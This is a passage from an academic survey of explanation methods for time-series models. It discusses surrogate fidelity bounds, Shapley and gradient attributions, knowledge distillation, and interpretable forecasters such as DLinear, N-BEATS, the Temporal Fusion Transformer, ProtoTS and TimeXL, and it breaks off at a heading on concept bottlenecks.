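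$$|\delta_{\text{approx}} - \delta_{\text{true}}| \le \epsilon_{cf} + \epsilon_{rec}$$

Here $\epsilon_{rec}$ is the difference between the original model's predictions from real and rebuilt series, and $\epsilon_{cf}$ is the corresponding error for changed series. If the true effects differ by $\Delta$ and the two errors add up to less than $\Delta/2$, the estimated effects keep the same order as the true ones. For example, if a promotion adds 30 sales and a holiday adds 20, a combined error below 5 preserves the order. With a combined error of 6, the estimates could be 24 for the promotion and 26 for the holiday.

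The mathematics is sound, so the guarantee depends on whether its premises hold. The premise about $\epsilon_{rec}$ is easy to check by running the original model on real and rebuilt series. The theorem as stated requires only a sufficiently small $\epsilon_{cf}$, but the proof guarantees nothing if $\epsilon_{rec}$ alone exceeds $\Delta/2$, however small $\epsilon_{cf}$ is.

The premise about $\epsilon_{cf}$ is much harder to verify. $\epsilon_{cf}$ measures how far the original model's prediction for TimeSAE's altered series is from its prediction for the series that the change would really have produced. A shop, for example, does not know what last month's sales would have been without the promotion. If a concept has no name, even the real change it corresponds to is unclear. One could define the true counterfactual as whatever the decoder produces, but then $\epsilon_{cf}$ is zero by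 definition and the theorem does not cover changes outside TimeSAE.

Artificial data avoid this difficulty. In FreqShapes, the researchers changed the shape or spacing of the spikes directly and compared the effect on the original model with TimeSAE's estimate. Across 200 changes, the rank correlation between true and estimated effects was 0.94. This is good evidence that TimeSAE can roughly rank concepts for a simple classifier.

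It also shows that the theorem's condition did not hold for every pair, because otherwise the correlation would have been exactly 1. The reported errors add up to 0.066, so two effects must be more than 0.132 apart for the guarantee to apply. If the classifier's output is a probability, every effect lies between −1 and 1, so at most 16 effects can all be that far apart. The paper's statement that the condition holds on FreqShapes can therefore apply only to selected pairs or to an average gap. Concepts with similar effects may still appear in the wrong order.

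For forecasting, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.90 on ETTh1 but does not explain how the researchers knew the true effects. It also reports correlations with true effects for data unlike the training data, even though it states that the true effects are unavailable for that data. The evidence for the theorem is therefore much weaker in forecasting than in classification.

The paper's general definition of faithfulness is weaker than the theorem's. It requires only that one can predict the original model's output from the explanation, which signalling also allows. TimeSAE's decoder could turn a concept that only encodes the label into a typical beat, just as the conditioner in TimeX++ could with a coded mask. TimeSAE's reconstruction loss discourages this, because a typical beat differs from the real one, but a strong enough sparsity penalty could outweigh that loss.

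## What a surrogate's agreement proves about the original model

People who use a surrogate to explain a model infer that the two models rely on the same inputs because they make the same predictions. This inference holds only if the models agree on more than the inputs someone has tested, because many explanation methods also run the surrogate on altered inputs. The method must also give similar explanations to models that agree on all these inputs, which Shapley values do and gradients do not.

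### Two forecasters with the same record

Suppose a shop's sales repeat exactly every week. The original model forecasts each day's sales by copying the value from 7 days earlier, while the surrogate copies the value from 14 days earlier. Their forecasts are identical on every day in the records, so the surrogate's fidelity is perfect, and more data from the same period would not change that.

A promotion then lifts last Saturday's sales from 100 to 150. For next Saturday, the original forecasts 150 and the surrogate forecasts 100. The surrogate's explanation ("because of sales two weeks earlier") was wrong about the original from the start, but no one could have discovered this from the records.

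Many other surrogates would fit the records equally well. Any forecaster of the form

$$g(t) = w\,y(t-7) + (1-w)\,y(t-14)$$

matches the original on all past data, whatever the value of $w$. With $w = 0.5$, it would forecast 125 after the promotion.

The problem remains even though real sales never repeat exactly. If Saturday sales typically change by 2 from one week to the next, the predictions of the surrogate that uses the wrong week typically differ from the original model's by 2 sales, which would look like excellent fidelity.

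*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a similar gap between a scientific model and the world. A model can predict every outcome correctly without working the way the phenomenon works, and better predictions do not close the gap, because checking outcomes does not test structure. A fidelity check has the same limit, because it compares only the outputs of the surrogate and the original model. But a developer explaining a model has an advantage over a scientist explaining the world. Nobody can rerun last month without the promotion, but the developer can run the original model on a window with the promotion removed.

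Oh and Jin's argument also implies that a faithful explanation would describe how the shop's forecaster uses past sales, not why customers buy.

### What agreement guarantees for Shapley values

To compute interventional Shapley values, an algorithm runs the model on mixed inputs, which combine some values from the window being explained with others from elsewhere in the data. Suppose the outputs of the original $f$ and the surrogate $g$ differ by at most $e$ on every mixed input. Each $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula is an average of outputs on mixed inputs, so it also differs by at most $e$ between the two models. In each contribution $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, both terms can be off by $e$ in opposite directions, so the contribution differs by at most $2e$. A Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions, with weights that add up to 1, so

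$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \le 2e$$

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a more general result that also covers several other methods that remove inputs.

In the earlier example with two features, the surrogate gave 40 to the promotion and 30 to last week's high sales. If $e$ is 3, the original's value for the promotion must lie between 34 and 46. The promotion must also rank first in the original, because the gap of 10 between the two features can differ by at most $2e$, or 6, between the surrogate and the original. This limit holds because the difference between two features' Shapley values is a weighted average of differences between two predictions.

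The bound also holds if $e$ is the average difference over the mixed inputs, weighted as in the Shapley formula, instead of the largest difference. Suppose the models' predictions differ by 3 sales on 90% of the mixed inputs and by 200 on the rest. The average difference is 22.7, so a Shapley value could be off by about 45, more than the promotion's entire score.

A fidelity check on past data does not measure this average. In the shop with repeating sales, one mixed input keeps last Saturday's 100 sales but replaces the value for the Saturday before that with 60, taken from a quiet Monday. No such window exists in the records. The original forecasts 100 and the surrogate 60, so they differ by 40 even though their measured difference on real windows is zero.

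It may be impossible to check the condition for TsSHAP and the AutoGluon surrogate. Some mixed rows of their features correspond to no possible sales history, so the original model has no input to run on.

Observational Shapley values avoid unrealistic combinations of inputs. Lin and colleagues show that, for these values, a surrogate's scores match the original's if the two models agree on realistic inputs. But in the shop with repeating sales, the matching scores no longer show which lag the original uses. If average sales are 80 and the forecast is 100, each of the two lags scores 10 in both models, because knowing one lag reveals the other.

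### Why gradients have no such bound

Explanations based on gradients can differ greatly between two models whose outputs are almost the same. Suppose the surrogate equals the original plus a tiny, rapid ripple:

$$g(x) = f(x) + e\sin\!\left(\frac{x}{e^2}\right), \qquad g'(x) = f'(x) + \frac{1}{e}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{e^2}\right)$$

With $e = 0.01$, the outputs differ by at most 0.01, but the slopes at $x = 0$ differ by 100. With $e = 0.001$, the outputs differ by at most 0.001, and the slopes differ by 1,000.

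Integrated gradients average the slope along a path, which removes the problem for a single input but not for two. On the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the two inputs are always equal, so adding $e\sin((x_1 - x_2)/e^2)$ to the original model leaves its output there unchanged. Yet the added term raises the slope for $x_1$ by $1/e$ at every point on the path and lowers the slope for $x_2$ by the same amount. With $e = 0.01$, the first input's score rises by 100 and the second's falls by 100. The total stays the same, so checking that the scores add up would not reveal the problem.

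Training is unlikely to produce such a rapid ripple, and a limit on how sharply both models can curve would restore a bound. But a fidelity score contains no information about that curvature.

Neither result applies to TimeX's keep-probabilities, because the generator that produces them has no counterpart in the original model. The original model therefore has no map that they could be close to.

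### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would be the same model, so nobody would need the original. A surrogate simple enough to read must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a user who doesn't know which ones cannot trust any of them.

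This is a strong argument against presenting a surrogate as a complete account of the original model. But a narrower statement can be true without describing the whole model. For example, anyone can run the original to check that "the forecast falls from 120 to 95 when the promotion flag is off". The more serious risk is in the 90% of cases where the predictions match, because the two models may arrive at the same prediction in different ways.

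Rudin makes the same point with the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. By her account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only those two, just as the shop's surrogate uses the wrong week. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

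### How far measuring fidelity answers it

Zhao and Ma reply that trustworthy explanation through surrogates is a manageable goal because fidelity is "quantifiable and verifiable". A developer can report how often the models disagree and withhold the explanation when they do, which answers the objection about the 10%. Measuring fidelity can also expose programming mistakes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), reading the wrong entry in LIME's output reversed every local model and turned a positive fidelity score negative.

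But the reply does not address the COMPAS example. In the example of the shop with repeating sales, a developer could measure fidelity perfectly, report an error of zero and still give the wrong explanation.

An average can also hide large errors in the cases that matter. Suppose a surrogate is off by 2 sales on ordinary days and by 40 on promotion days, which make up 5% of the year. Its average error is 3.9 sales. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this effect with local surrogates for a neural classifier. Near the input being explained, the mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.109, about twice the 0.054 for the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the average. All the explained inputs lay near the classifier's decision boundary, where a simple formula is likely to be least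 accurate.

Burger also found that surrogates with nearly the same fidelity can give different explanations. He used LIME's fitting procedure to explain 250 predictions by a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, trained on US census data. Shuffling the values of some or all features among the sampled records kept the surrogates' average error between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of cases. Drawing a new sample without shuffling changed it in 8% of cases, so about half of the instability was ordinary sampling variation. Differing explanations may both be correct, because a linear formula can describe different aspects of a nonlinear model depending on the sample.

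Even a small loss of fidelity can matter if it affects what makes the original model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to regression networks. Some matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models, and several predicted the data less accurately than a linear model trained directly on it. A company that uses AutoGluon because it is slightly more accurate than exponential smoothing could likewise get an explanation that covers only what the two methods have in common.

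### Approximate explanations that are still useful

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply to Rudin differently in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate, but argue that these explanations can still help users predict what a model will do and decide when to overrule it. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI system highlighted parts of the X-ray.

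An explanation can provide these benefits without describing the original model's calculation. A planner who believes that the shop's forecast copies sales from two weeks earlier will correctly predict the forecast in every ordinary week. But the belief will lead to wrong predictions after a promotion, when the planner is more likely to need it.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations to idealised scientific models, which can be useful even though they are partly false. The comparison depends on knowing where the explanation departs from the original model and by how much. Engineers who ignore air resistance know roughly when that becomes a problem, but the planner can't learn from a fidelity score measured on ordinary weeks that promotions are a problem for the surrogate.

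Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* gives some evidence to the contrary. In its comparison, the black box had an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. Predictors built from the black box's explanations were nearly as accurate as the black box. This supports using surrogates as summaries, but their accuracy does not show which of two correlated inputs the black box used.

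These replies also assume that nobody designed the original model to mislead. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP often run the model on unrealistic inputs. A developer can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature by making it behave differently on those inputs, and a high fidelity score on real data would not reveal this. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes that post-hoc explanations have very limited use when the parties have conflicting interests, as a lender and a rejected applicant might.

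### How well neural networks imitate each other

The surrogates in these examples have so far matched the original's predictions closely, but a neural surrogate may fail to do even that. Evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested how closely students match their teachers.

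A student with the same architecture as its teacher matched the teacher's answer on over 99% of new images in an easy task, recognising handwritten digits. On photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even when the researchers added artificial images to the student's training data. When the teacher was an average of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached about 86% agreement.

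Some of this agreement had little to do with imitation. Students trained on a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did, because accurate networks give the same correct answer on many images. Anyone reporting a surrogate's fidelity could include the same comparison by training another surrogate on a different forecaster and measuring how well it matches the original forecaster.

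The main obstacle was training. In a simpler experiment where student and teacher had the same architecture, students agreed with their teachers on only 79% of their own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The teacher's weights would have given perfect agreement, but training from a random start did not find a perfect solution. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student started from a mixture in which the teacher's weights counted for at least 37.5%.

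This is encouraging for TimeX, whose explanation encoder starts with the original model's weights. But without an agreement figure, it is unclear how close the finished surrogate stays to the original.

Newer experiments are more favourable to distillation, at least for images. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) compared students trained on a teacher's predictions with students trained on the true labels. Agreement with the teacher never reached 100%. But in image classification, the distilled students' internal representations were more similar to the teacher's than those of the label-trained students, although the distilled students had learned only from the teacher's outputs. In language models, they were often less similar. The experiments did not include time series, so it is unclear which result would hold for forecasting models.

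*What Do Students Learn?* (2026) also found that imitation affects how many features a network uses. Teachers used about 59 features per input and their students about 60, while networks with the students' architecture that were trained without a teacher used 71. But a student can use as many features as its teacher without using the same ones.

The evidence from language models is less favourable. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared student models' written reasoning with their teachers'. On one set of arithmetic problems, small students gave the same final answer as a large teacher up to 94.5% of the time. But on most tasks, a student's accuracy had almost no relation to how closely its reasoning resembled the teacher's. The study measured resemblance mainly by word overlap, and written reasoning may not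 reflect a network's computation, so this is only indirect evidence about the inputs each model relied on.

*Good Teachers Explain* (2024) describes a way to make a student's reasons more like its teacher's by training the student to match the teacher's explanations as well as its predictions. This improved both the student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher. Training a surrogate this way requires explanations of the original model, and a developer who already has reliable ones has less need for a surrogate.

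### Testing whether the reasons match

The most direct test is to change an input and run both models. In the example, if a developer raised last Saturday's sales to 150, only the original model's forecast would change. Inputs that usually move together, such as the two lags, have to be separated in the test, because changing both by the same amount would not show which one each model uses.

The altered inputs should also be possible. When Burger added random noise to census records, about 73% of the results were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, while resampling real records produced no impossible values. But resampling whole windows from the shop's records would keep the two lags equal, so it would never expose the wrong surrogate. Changing one lag by a realistic amount, such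 as the effect of an earlier promotion, would be better.

For Shapley values, the developer can run both models on a random sample of the mixed inputs. Twice the average difference between their outputs estimates how far each of the surrogate's values could be from the original's. If the average difference is 1.5 sales, each value should be within about 3 sales. For a handful of forecasts, the developer might as well use these runs to estimate the original's Shapley values directly. The test is more useful when the developer uses the surrogate to explain thousands of forecasts and can check a sample of them.

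Another test is to leave both models unchanged and compare them after the data shift, for example when the shop moves its Saturday promotion to a Wednesday. The developer should report the weeks after the change separately, so that ordinary weeks don't dominate the average. The test covers only the inputs that changed. If the forecasts still agree, the surrogate probably isn't using Saturday as a proxy for promotions, but it could still be using the wrong lag.

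Developers can also train several surrogates with different random seeds or sets of features, keep those with similar fidelity, and compare their explanations, all without running the original model again. If one surrogate attributes the output entirely to last week and another to the week before, the training data do not determine which is right. Agreement between the surrogates is weaker evidence, because they may share a bias. For example, a tree algorithm that breaks ties by choosing the first column would pick the same lag every time unless the developer also changed the column order.

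Where the surrogates disagree, the developer knows which inputs to test on the original model. Changing last week's sales and the previous week's separately would take only two extra forecasts and show which of them the original uses.

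## Forecasters with explanations built in: N-BEATS, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and concept bottlenecks

If people can read a forecaster's own calculation, they don't need to ask whether a surrogate relies on the same inputs. In the shop whose sales repeat every week, a linear forecaster's weights show whether it copies sales from 7 or 14 days earlier, which people can't tell from the sales records. But most forecasters with built-in explanations make only part of the calculation readable. Some express the forecast as a sum of readable terms, while others show the weights a network gives its inputs or compare the current situation with typical cases.

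### DLinear: one weight per past reading

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced DLinear in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* to challenge the popularity of transformers. DLinear smooths the look-back window with a moving average of 25 readings to get a trend, and subtracts the trend from the window to get a remainder. It multiplies each part by its own table of weights and adds the results:

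$$\hat{y} = C\,x_{\text{trend}} + B\,x_{\text{remainder}} + b$$

Each table has one weight for every pair of past and future time steps, so next Saturday's forecast can have a different explanation from Tuesday's. DLinear evidently learned the daily and weekly cycles in hourly road-traffic data, since the latest reading had high weights in forecasts for 24 hours ahead, 48 hours ahead and so on, and even higher weights in forecasts for whole weeks ahead.

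The forecast is exactly this sum, but reading the two tables separately can mislead a user. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that DLinear can represent exactly the same forecasts as ordinary linear regression. If $D$ is the moving average, DLinear's forecast equals $(B - BD + CD)\,x$ plus a constant, and many pairs of tables give the same combined weights.

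Suppose the window has two days and the trend on both days is their average. Here are two possible sets of weights:

| | Trend, day 1 | Trend, day 2 | Remainder, day 1 | Remainder, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Second model | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

For sales of 100 and 120, the trend is 110 on both days and the remainders are −10 and 10. Both models forecast 120 because they always copy day 2, although the second model's trend weights make it look as if only day 1 matters. Different weights can also give the same forecasts with the real moving average, because adding $MD$ to $B$ and subtracting $M(I-D)$ from $C$ leaves every forecast unchanged for any matrix $M$. Users should therefore read the combined weights, which are 0 and 1 for both models here. Zeng and colleagues plotted the separate tables, and started training from equal weights to make the plots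 smoother.

In a 2022 comparison, simple linear models beat five transformers on nine datasets, mostly by 20% to 50%. Later transformers did better, and *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. It cites FITS, which matches the transformer PatchTST on standard benchmarks with only about 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. Toner and Darlow showed that FITS, too, is equivalent to linear regression if it keeps all frequencies and the look-back window is at least about as long as the horizon. A forecaster can therefore be competitive and still have a complete, readable set of weights.

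DLinear has limited flexibility. It uses the same weights in every window, so it cannot rely on last week's sales in ordinary weeks and last year's in holiday weeks. It also forecasts each variable only from that variable's own past.

### N-BEATS: a trend plus a season

N-BEATS explains the shape of the forecast instead of the contribution of each reading. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a generic version and an interpretable one. The interpretable version measures time as $t = 0, 1/H, \dots, (H-1)/H$ over a horizon of $H$ steps and adds up two curves:

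$$\text{trend}(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{p} a_i t^i, \qquad \text{season}(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor H/2-1 \rfloor} \big[b_i\cos(2\pi i t) + c_i \sin(2\pi i t)\big]$$

The trend is a polynomial of low degree $p$, such as 2 or 3, so it changes slowly. The season is a sum of waves that each fit into the horizon a whole number of times. For a shop forecasting four quarters, a simple case might look like this:

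| Quarter | Trend, $100 + 20t$ | Season, $10\cos(2\pi t)$ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 2 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 3 | 110 | −10 | 100 |
| 4 | 115 | 0 | 115 |

Each block of the network passes the look-back window through four fully connected layers, which output the coefficients of the block's curve. The block also estimates which part of the window its curve accounts for and subtracts that part before the next block begins. Three trend blocks come first, then three season blocks, and the forecast is the sum of all their curves.

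The sum is exact, but the 100, the 20 and the 10 come from a network that nobody can interpret. A planner learns that N-BEATS forecasts sales growth of 20 a year, but not which past sales led to that forecast. If a one-off promotion at the end of the window had pushed up the trend, the decomposition would look the same as for genuine growth. To tell the two apart, the planner would need a post-hoc method or a test that changes the window.

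The division between trend and season is also less certain than their sum. Suppose the forecast includes a bump of 0, 10, 10 and 0 over the four quarters. The trend $60t - 80t^2$ produces this bump exactly, and so does the season $5 - 5\cos(2\pi t) + 5\sin(2\pi t)$. Training penalises errors only in the total forecast, so the loss doesn't determine whether the bump is labelled trend or season. When $H$ is even, the season has $H-1$ useful coefficients for $H$ forecast values and can imitate almost any shape. In the six examples that Oreshkin and colleagues plotted, though, the division looked sensible, with smooth trends and regular seasons.

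A "season" in N-BEATS also need not match a calendar season. For the monthly series of M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series, the horizon was 18 months, so the waves in the formula last 18, 9, 6 or fewer months. None lasts 12, so N-BEATS has to combine several of them to form an annual pattern.

The interpretable version of N-BEATS lost almost no accuracy on M4. Its percentage error was 11.174, compared with 11.168 for the generic version and 11.374 for the competition's winner. The gap was larger on tourism data, where the interpretable version's error was 18.97 and the generic version's was 18.47. These older results come from the median forecast of 180 models, which doesn't have an exact decomposition of its own. Suppose three models forecast 100 + 0, 80 + 25 and 90 + 30, where each sum is trend plus seasonality. The median forecast is 105, but the median trend and median seasonality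 add up to 115.

### PatchDecomp: a contribution per stretch of input

*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) attributes its forecast to stretches of the input, called patches. It encodes each patch separately, so no patch's code contains information from another. It then combines the codes in a single attention step and does only linear calculations afterwards, so it can split the forecast for each time step into one contribution per patch, with a sign and a unit. Tomioka and Yoshimura tested it on electricity prices, using a week of hourly data to predict the next day. They divided every variable, including the expected demand and generation for the day ahead, into 24-hour patches. For the Belgian market, the largest contributions came from the previous day's prices and from the next day's expected demand and generation.

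The contributions add up to the forecast, but they do not show how it would change if a patch were missing. Suppose two patches have attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 50 and 100. Their contributions are 30 and 40, so the forecast is 70. Without the first patch, the forecast would rise to 100 rather than fall by 30 to 40, because attention weights always add up to 1 and the second patch's weight would rise to 1.

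Scaling is another hidden influence on the forecast. PatchDecomp standardises each variable by its mean and standard deviation over the window, then converts the forecast back using the price's mean and standard deviation. A price spike early in the week raises both, so it can change the forecast even if its patch has a contribution of zero.

The table gives the mean absolute error for PatchDecomp, the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) and N-BEATSx, an extension of N-BEATS that accepts external variables.

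| Market | PatchDecomp | N-BEATSx | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.11 |
| PJM (United States) | 3.23 | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| Belgium | 5.36 | 5.54 | 5.37 |
| France | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.59 |
| Germany | 4.96 | 4.80 | 4.58 |

PatchDecomp had uneven results on seven standard datasets without external variables. For forecasts 192 steps ahead, it had the lowest squared error on the hourly electricity-transformer data ETTh1 (0.383, against 0.404 for DLinear). On ETTm1, which has similar data at 15-minute intervals, its error was 0.569 and DLinear's was 0.333.

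### The Temporal Fusion Transformer: weights instead of sums

Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) introduced the TFT in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*. It shows the user how much weight the network gives to each variable and each past time step. For a shop, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The TFT turns each variable, such as sales or a promotion flag, into a list of numbers.
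2. A small network looks at all the variables for a given day and gives each a weight. The weights add up to 1.
3. Each variable passes through its own small network, and the TFT takes the weighted sum of the results.
4. A recurrent network (an LSTM) processes these sums in order.
5. An attention step takes a weighted average over the days for each day of the forecast.
6. Further layers turn the result into a middle forecast and a likely range.

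The weighted sum in step 3 is

$$\tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)}\, \tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

where $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$ is the processed version of variable $j$ on day $t$ and $v_t^{(j)}$ is its weight. The attention in step 5 differs from that of an ordinary transformer, which runs several attention heads in parallel and lets each extract different information from a given day. A day's weight then means something different in each head. The TFT's heads all use the same information, so it can average their weights into one weight per day.

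These weights are part of the calculation, but a high weight need not mean a large effect. Suppose the holiday flag has a weight of 0.8 and last week's sales a weight of 0.2. If their processed values are 1 and 50, the flag adds 0.8 and the sales add 10. (In the real network the values are lists of numbers, but the same problem arises.)

In the published results for the TFT's forecasts of electricity use, the customer's identifier had a weight of 1.000. It was the only input in its group, the variables that don't change over time. The weights in each group add up to 1, so the identifier's weight would have been 1.000 even if it had no effect on the forecasts.

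A low weight can be equally misleading. In forecasts of grocery sales, the day of the week had a median weight of 0.007 among the past inputs and 0.065 among the future ones. Yet the attention weights showed a weekly pattern, so the TFT seems to have picked up the weekly cycle by looking back at earlier weeks. A variable with a low weight, such as a holiday flag, can also change the weights of other variables, because the network in step 2 uses all the variables to set each weight.

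In 2019, the TFT's errors on median forecasts were on average 7% lower than the next-best model's, and its errors on forecasts of the upper end of the range were 9% lower. It is still competitive on electricity prices in Tomioka and Yoshimura's comparison, but not on long horizons. Its squared error on ETTh1 at 192 steps was 0.648, compared with 0.404 for DLinear.

### Is attention an explanation?

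The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model began with language models. Tomioka and Yoshimura cite two 2019 papers, *Attention is not Explanation* by Jain and Wallace and *Is Attention Interpretable?* by Serrano and Smith, for the view that the weights are informative but cannot fully explain a model's behaviour. They add that the question is still controversial in forecasting.

Lim and colleagues offer the main case for treating attention weights as explanations. Although they did not specify daily cycles in the TFT, its average attention peaked at daily intervals for electricity and road traffic. For stock-market volatility, attention was spread evenly over the past year on average but shifted markedly around the 2008 financial crisis. When the researchers replaced the attention weights with fixed ones that could not adapt to each window, forecasts became less accurate in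 most tests, so the adaptive weights seem to improve accuracy, at least in the TFT.

This doesn't show that the weight on a particular day measures that day's importance. The recurrent network in step 4 has already mixed the days, so a high weight on Saturday may reflect information from Friday. The TFT also has a path that skips the attention step, which Lim and colleagues added so that the model could stay simple when attention wasn't needed. If a forecast mostly uses that path, the attention weights describe a calculation that has little effect on the forecast.

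Zeng and colleagues found that attention can make forecasts worse. When they replaced the attention layers in Informer, an earlier transformer forecaster, with linear layers, the error fell in seven of eight tests. When they shuffled the past readings of exchange rates, the average error of three transformers changed by little more than 0.1%, while the error of a linear model rose by 27%. If a forecaster does equally well with the days in random order, attention to particular days probably doesn't explain its accuracy. But these results are evidence about whether attention improves forecasts, and a model's explanation can be faithful even if its forecasts are poor.

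Deletion tests are more relevant. In Li and colleagues' test of MOMENT, deleting the readings with the most attention did worse than deleting random ones on two of four datasets. Tomioka and Yoshimura replaced each explanation's top-ranked 5% to 15% of inputs with averages. For the TFT, they ranked inputs by combining the variable and attention weights. PatchDecomp's forecasts changed more than the TFT's in all five electricity markets. That could mean PatchDecomp ranked its inputs better, or that its forecasts change more after any deletion. Random deletions would help show which, but the comparison included them only for PatchDecomp.

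They also trained each model five times with different random seeds. PatchDecomp highlighted roughly the same patches each time, while the TFT's weights varied considerably in some markets. The five TFT models may have relied on different inputs, in which case their weights could all be faithful. Even so, a user shouldn't treat the weights from one trained model as facts about the electricity market.

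On balance, attention weights are more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence. If the TFT gives last Saturday a high weight, the user can alter last Saturday's sales in the input and see whether the forecast changes.

### ProtoTS: a mixture of typical curves

ProtoTS explains a forecast by comparing it with typical cases. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoTS*, train a small set of prototypes, each of which has a typical curve and a position in the network's internal space. ProtoTS converts the current inputs into a position in the same space, measures its distance $d_i$ to each prototype, and mixes the curves $p_i$ accordingly:

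$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

Suppose the workday curve for electricity demand is 80 in the morning, 120 in the afternoon and 100 in the evening, and the holiday curve is 60, 70 and 110. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the forecast is 75, 107.5 and 102.5. A power-grid operator can see at once that ProtoTS forecasts a slightly quiet workday. Each prototype can also split into more specific ones, as in one example where a holiday prototype split into one for the Spring Festival (Chinese New Year) and one for other holidays.

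The mixture is exact, but the names are not part of the model. The researchers chose them by looking at the prototypes' curves and the days on which they were active. The network that calculates the distances is also opaque, so the user doesn't know whether a day counts as 25% holiday because of, for example, the calendar or an unusually cold morning.

The weights also don't show whether a day resembles any prototype. Distances of 1 and 2 to two prototypes give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do distances of 101 and 102. An unprecedented day can therefore look as typical as an ordinary one unless the user also sees the distances.

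In one study, 24 users saw forecasts with explanations and answered questions about the inputs, such as the season of the day shown. They were right 77% of the time with ProtoTS, 64% with the TFT and 62% with N-BEATSx. They also found ProtoTS much easier to use. But a user could recognize a summer day from the shape of the curve without learning why the model predicted that curve, so the study measured how readable the explanations are rather than how faithful.

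An expert can edit a prototype to change the forecaster itself, which is not possible with a surrogate's explanation. When an expert split the Spring Festival prototype in two, the squared error for that period fell from 0.099 to 0.090. The extra prototype also gave the model more freedom, which may account for some of the improvement.

ProtoTS was the most accurate model in Peng and colleagues' tests. On artificial electricity-demand data with 22 external variables, its average absolute error was 0.106, compared with 0.134 for TiDE, the next best, and 0.213 for the TFT. On the five electricity markets that Tomioka and Yoshimura also used, its average error was 0.218 on standardised prices, compared with 0.238 for the transformer TimeXer and 0.302 for the TFT. The two papers rank the older models differently. The TFT beat N-BEATSx in all five markets in Tomioka and Yoshimura's tests, but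 in only two of the five in Peng and colleagues'. Both papers used a week of data to predict one day, so the choice of other settings probably matters as much as some of the differences between models.

### TimeXL: prototypes and a language model

*TimeXL* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines prototypes for time series with prototypes for text, such as news or medical reports. It mainly predicts categories, for example whether a value will rise or fall. After training, it replaces each prototype with the most similar segment of a real series or text from the training data, which the user can then inspect. It scores similarity as $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the prototype and the closest segment of the input. Unlike in ProtoTS, an unusual input therefore gets low scores for every prototype.

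TimeXL then gives the text and the most relevant text prototypes to a language model, which makes its own prediction. A second language model compares such predictions with the true outcomes and criticises them, and a third uses the criticism to rewrite the texts, after which the prototype network trains again. The final prediction is a weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha\,\hat{y}_{\text{prototypes}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}_{\text{language model}}$$

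The prototypes explain only the first term. Suppose they give a rise a probability of 0.3, the language model predicts a rise, and $\alpha$ is 0.6. The combined score is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.58$, so TimeXL predicts a rise although the prototypes gave a fall the higher probability. The language model can write a reason for its prediction, but the formula doesn't guarantee that this reason led to the prediction. Jiang and colleagues report that TimeXL improves the area under the ROC curve by up to 8.9% over other methods on four real-world datasets.

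### Concept bottlenecks

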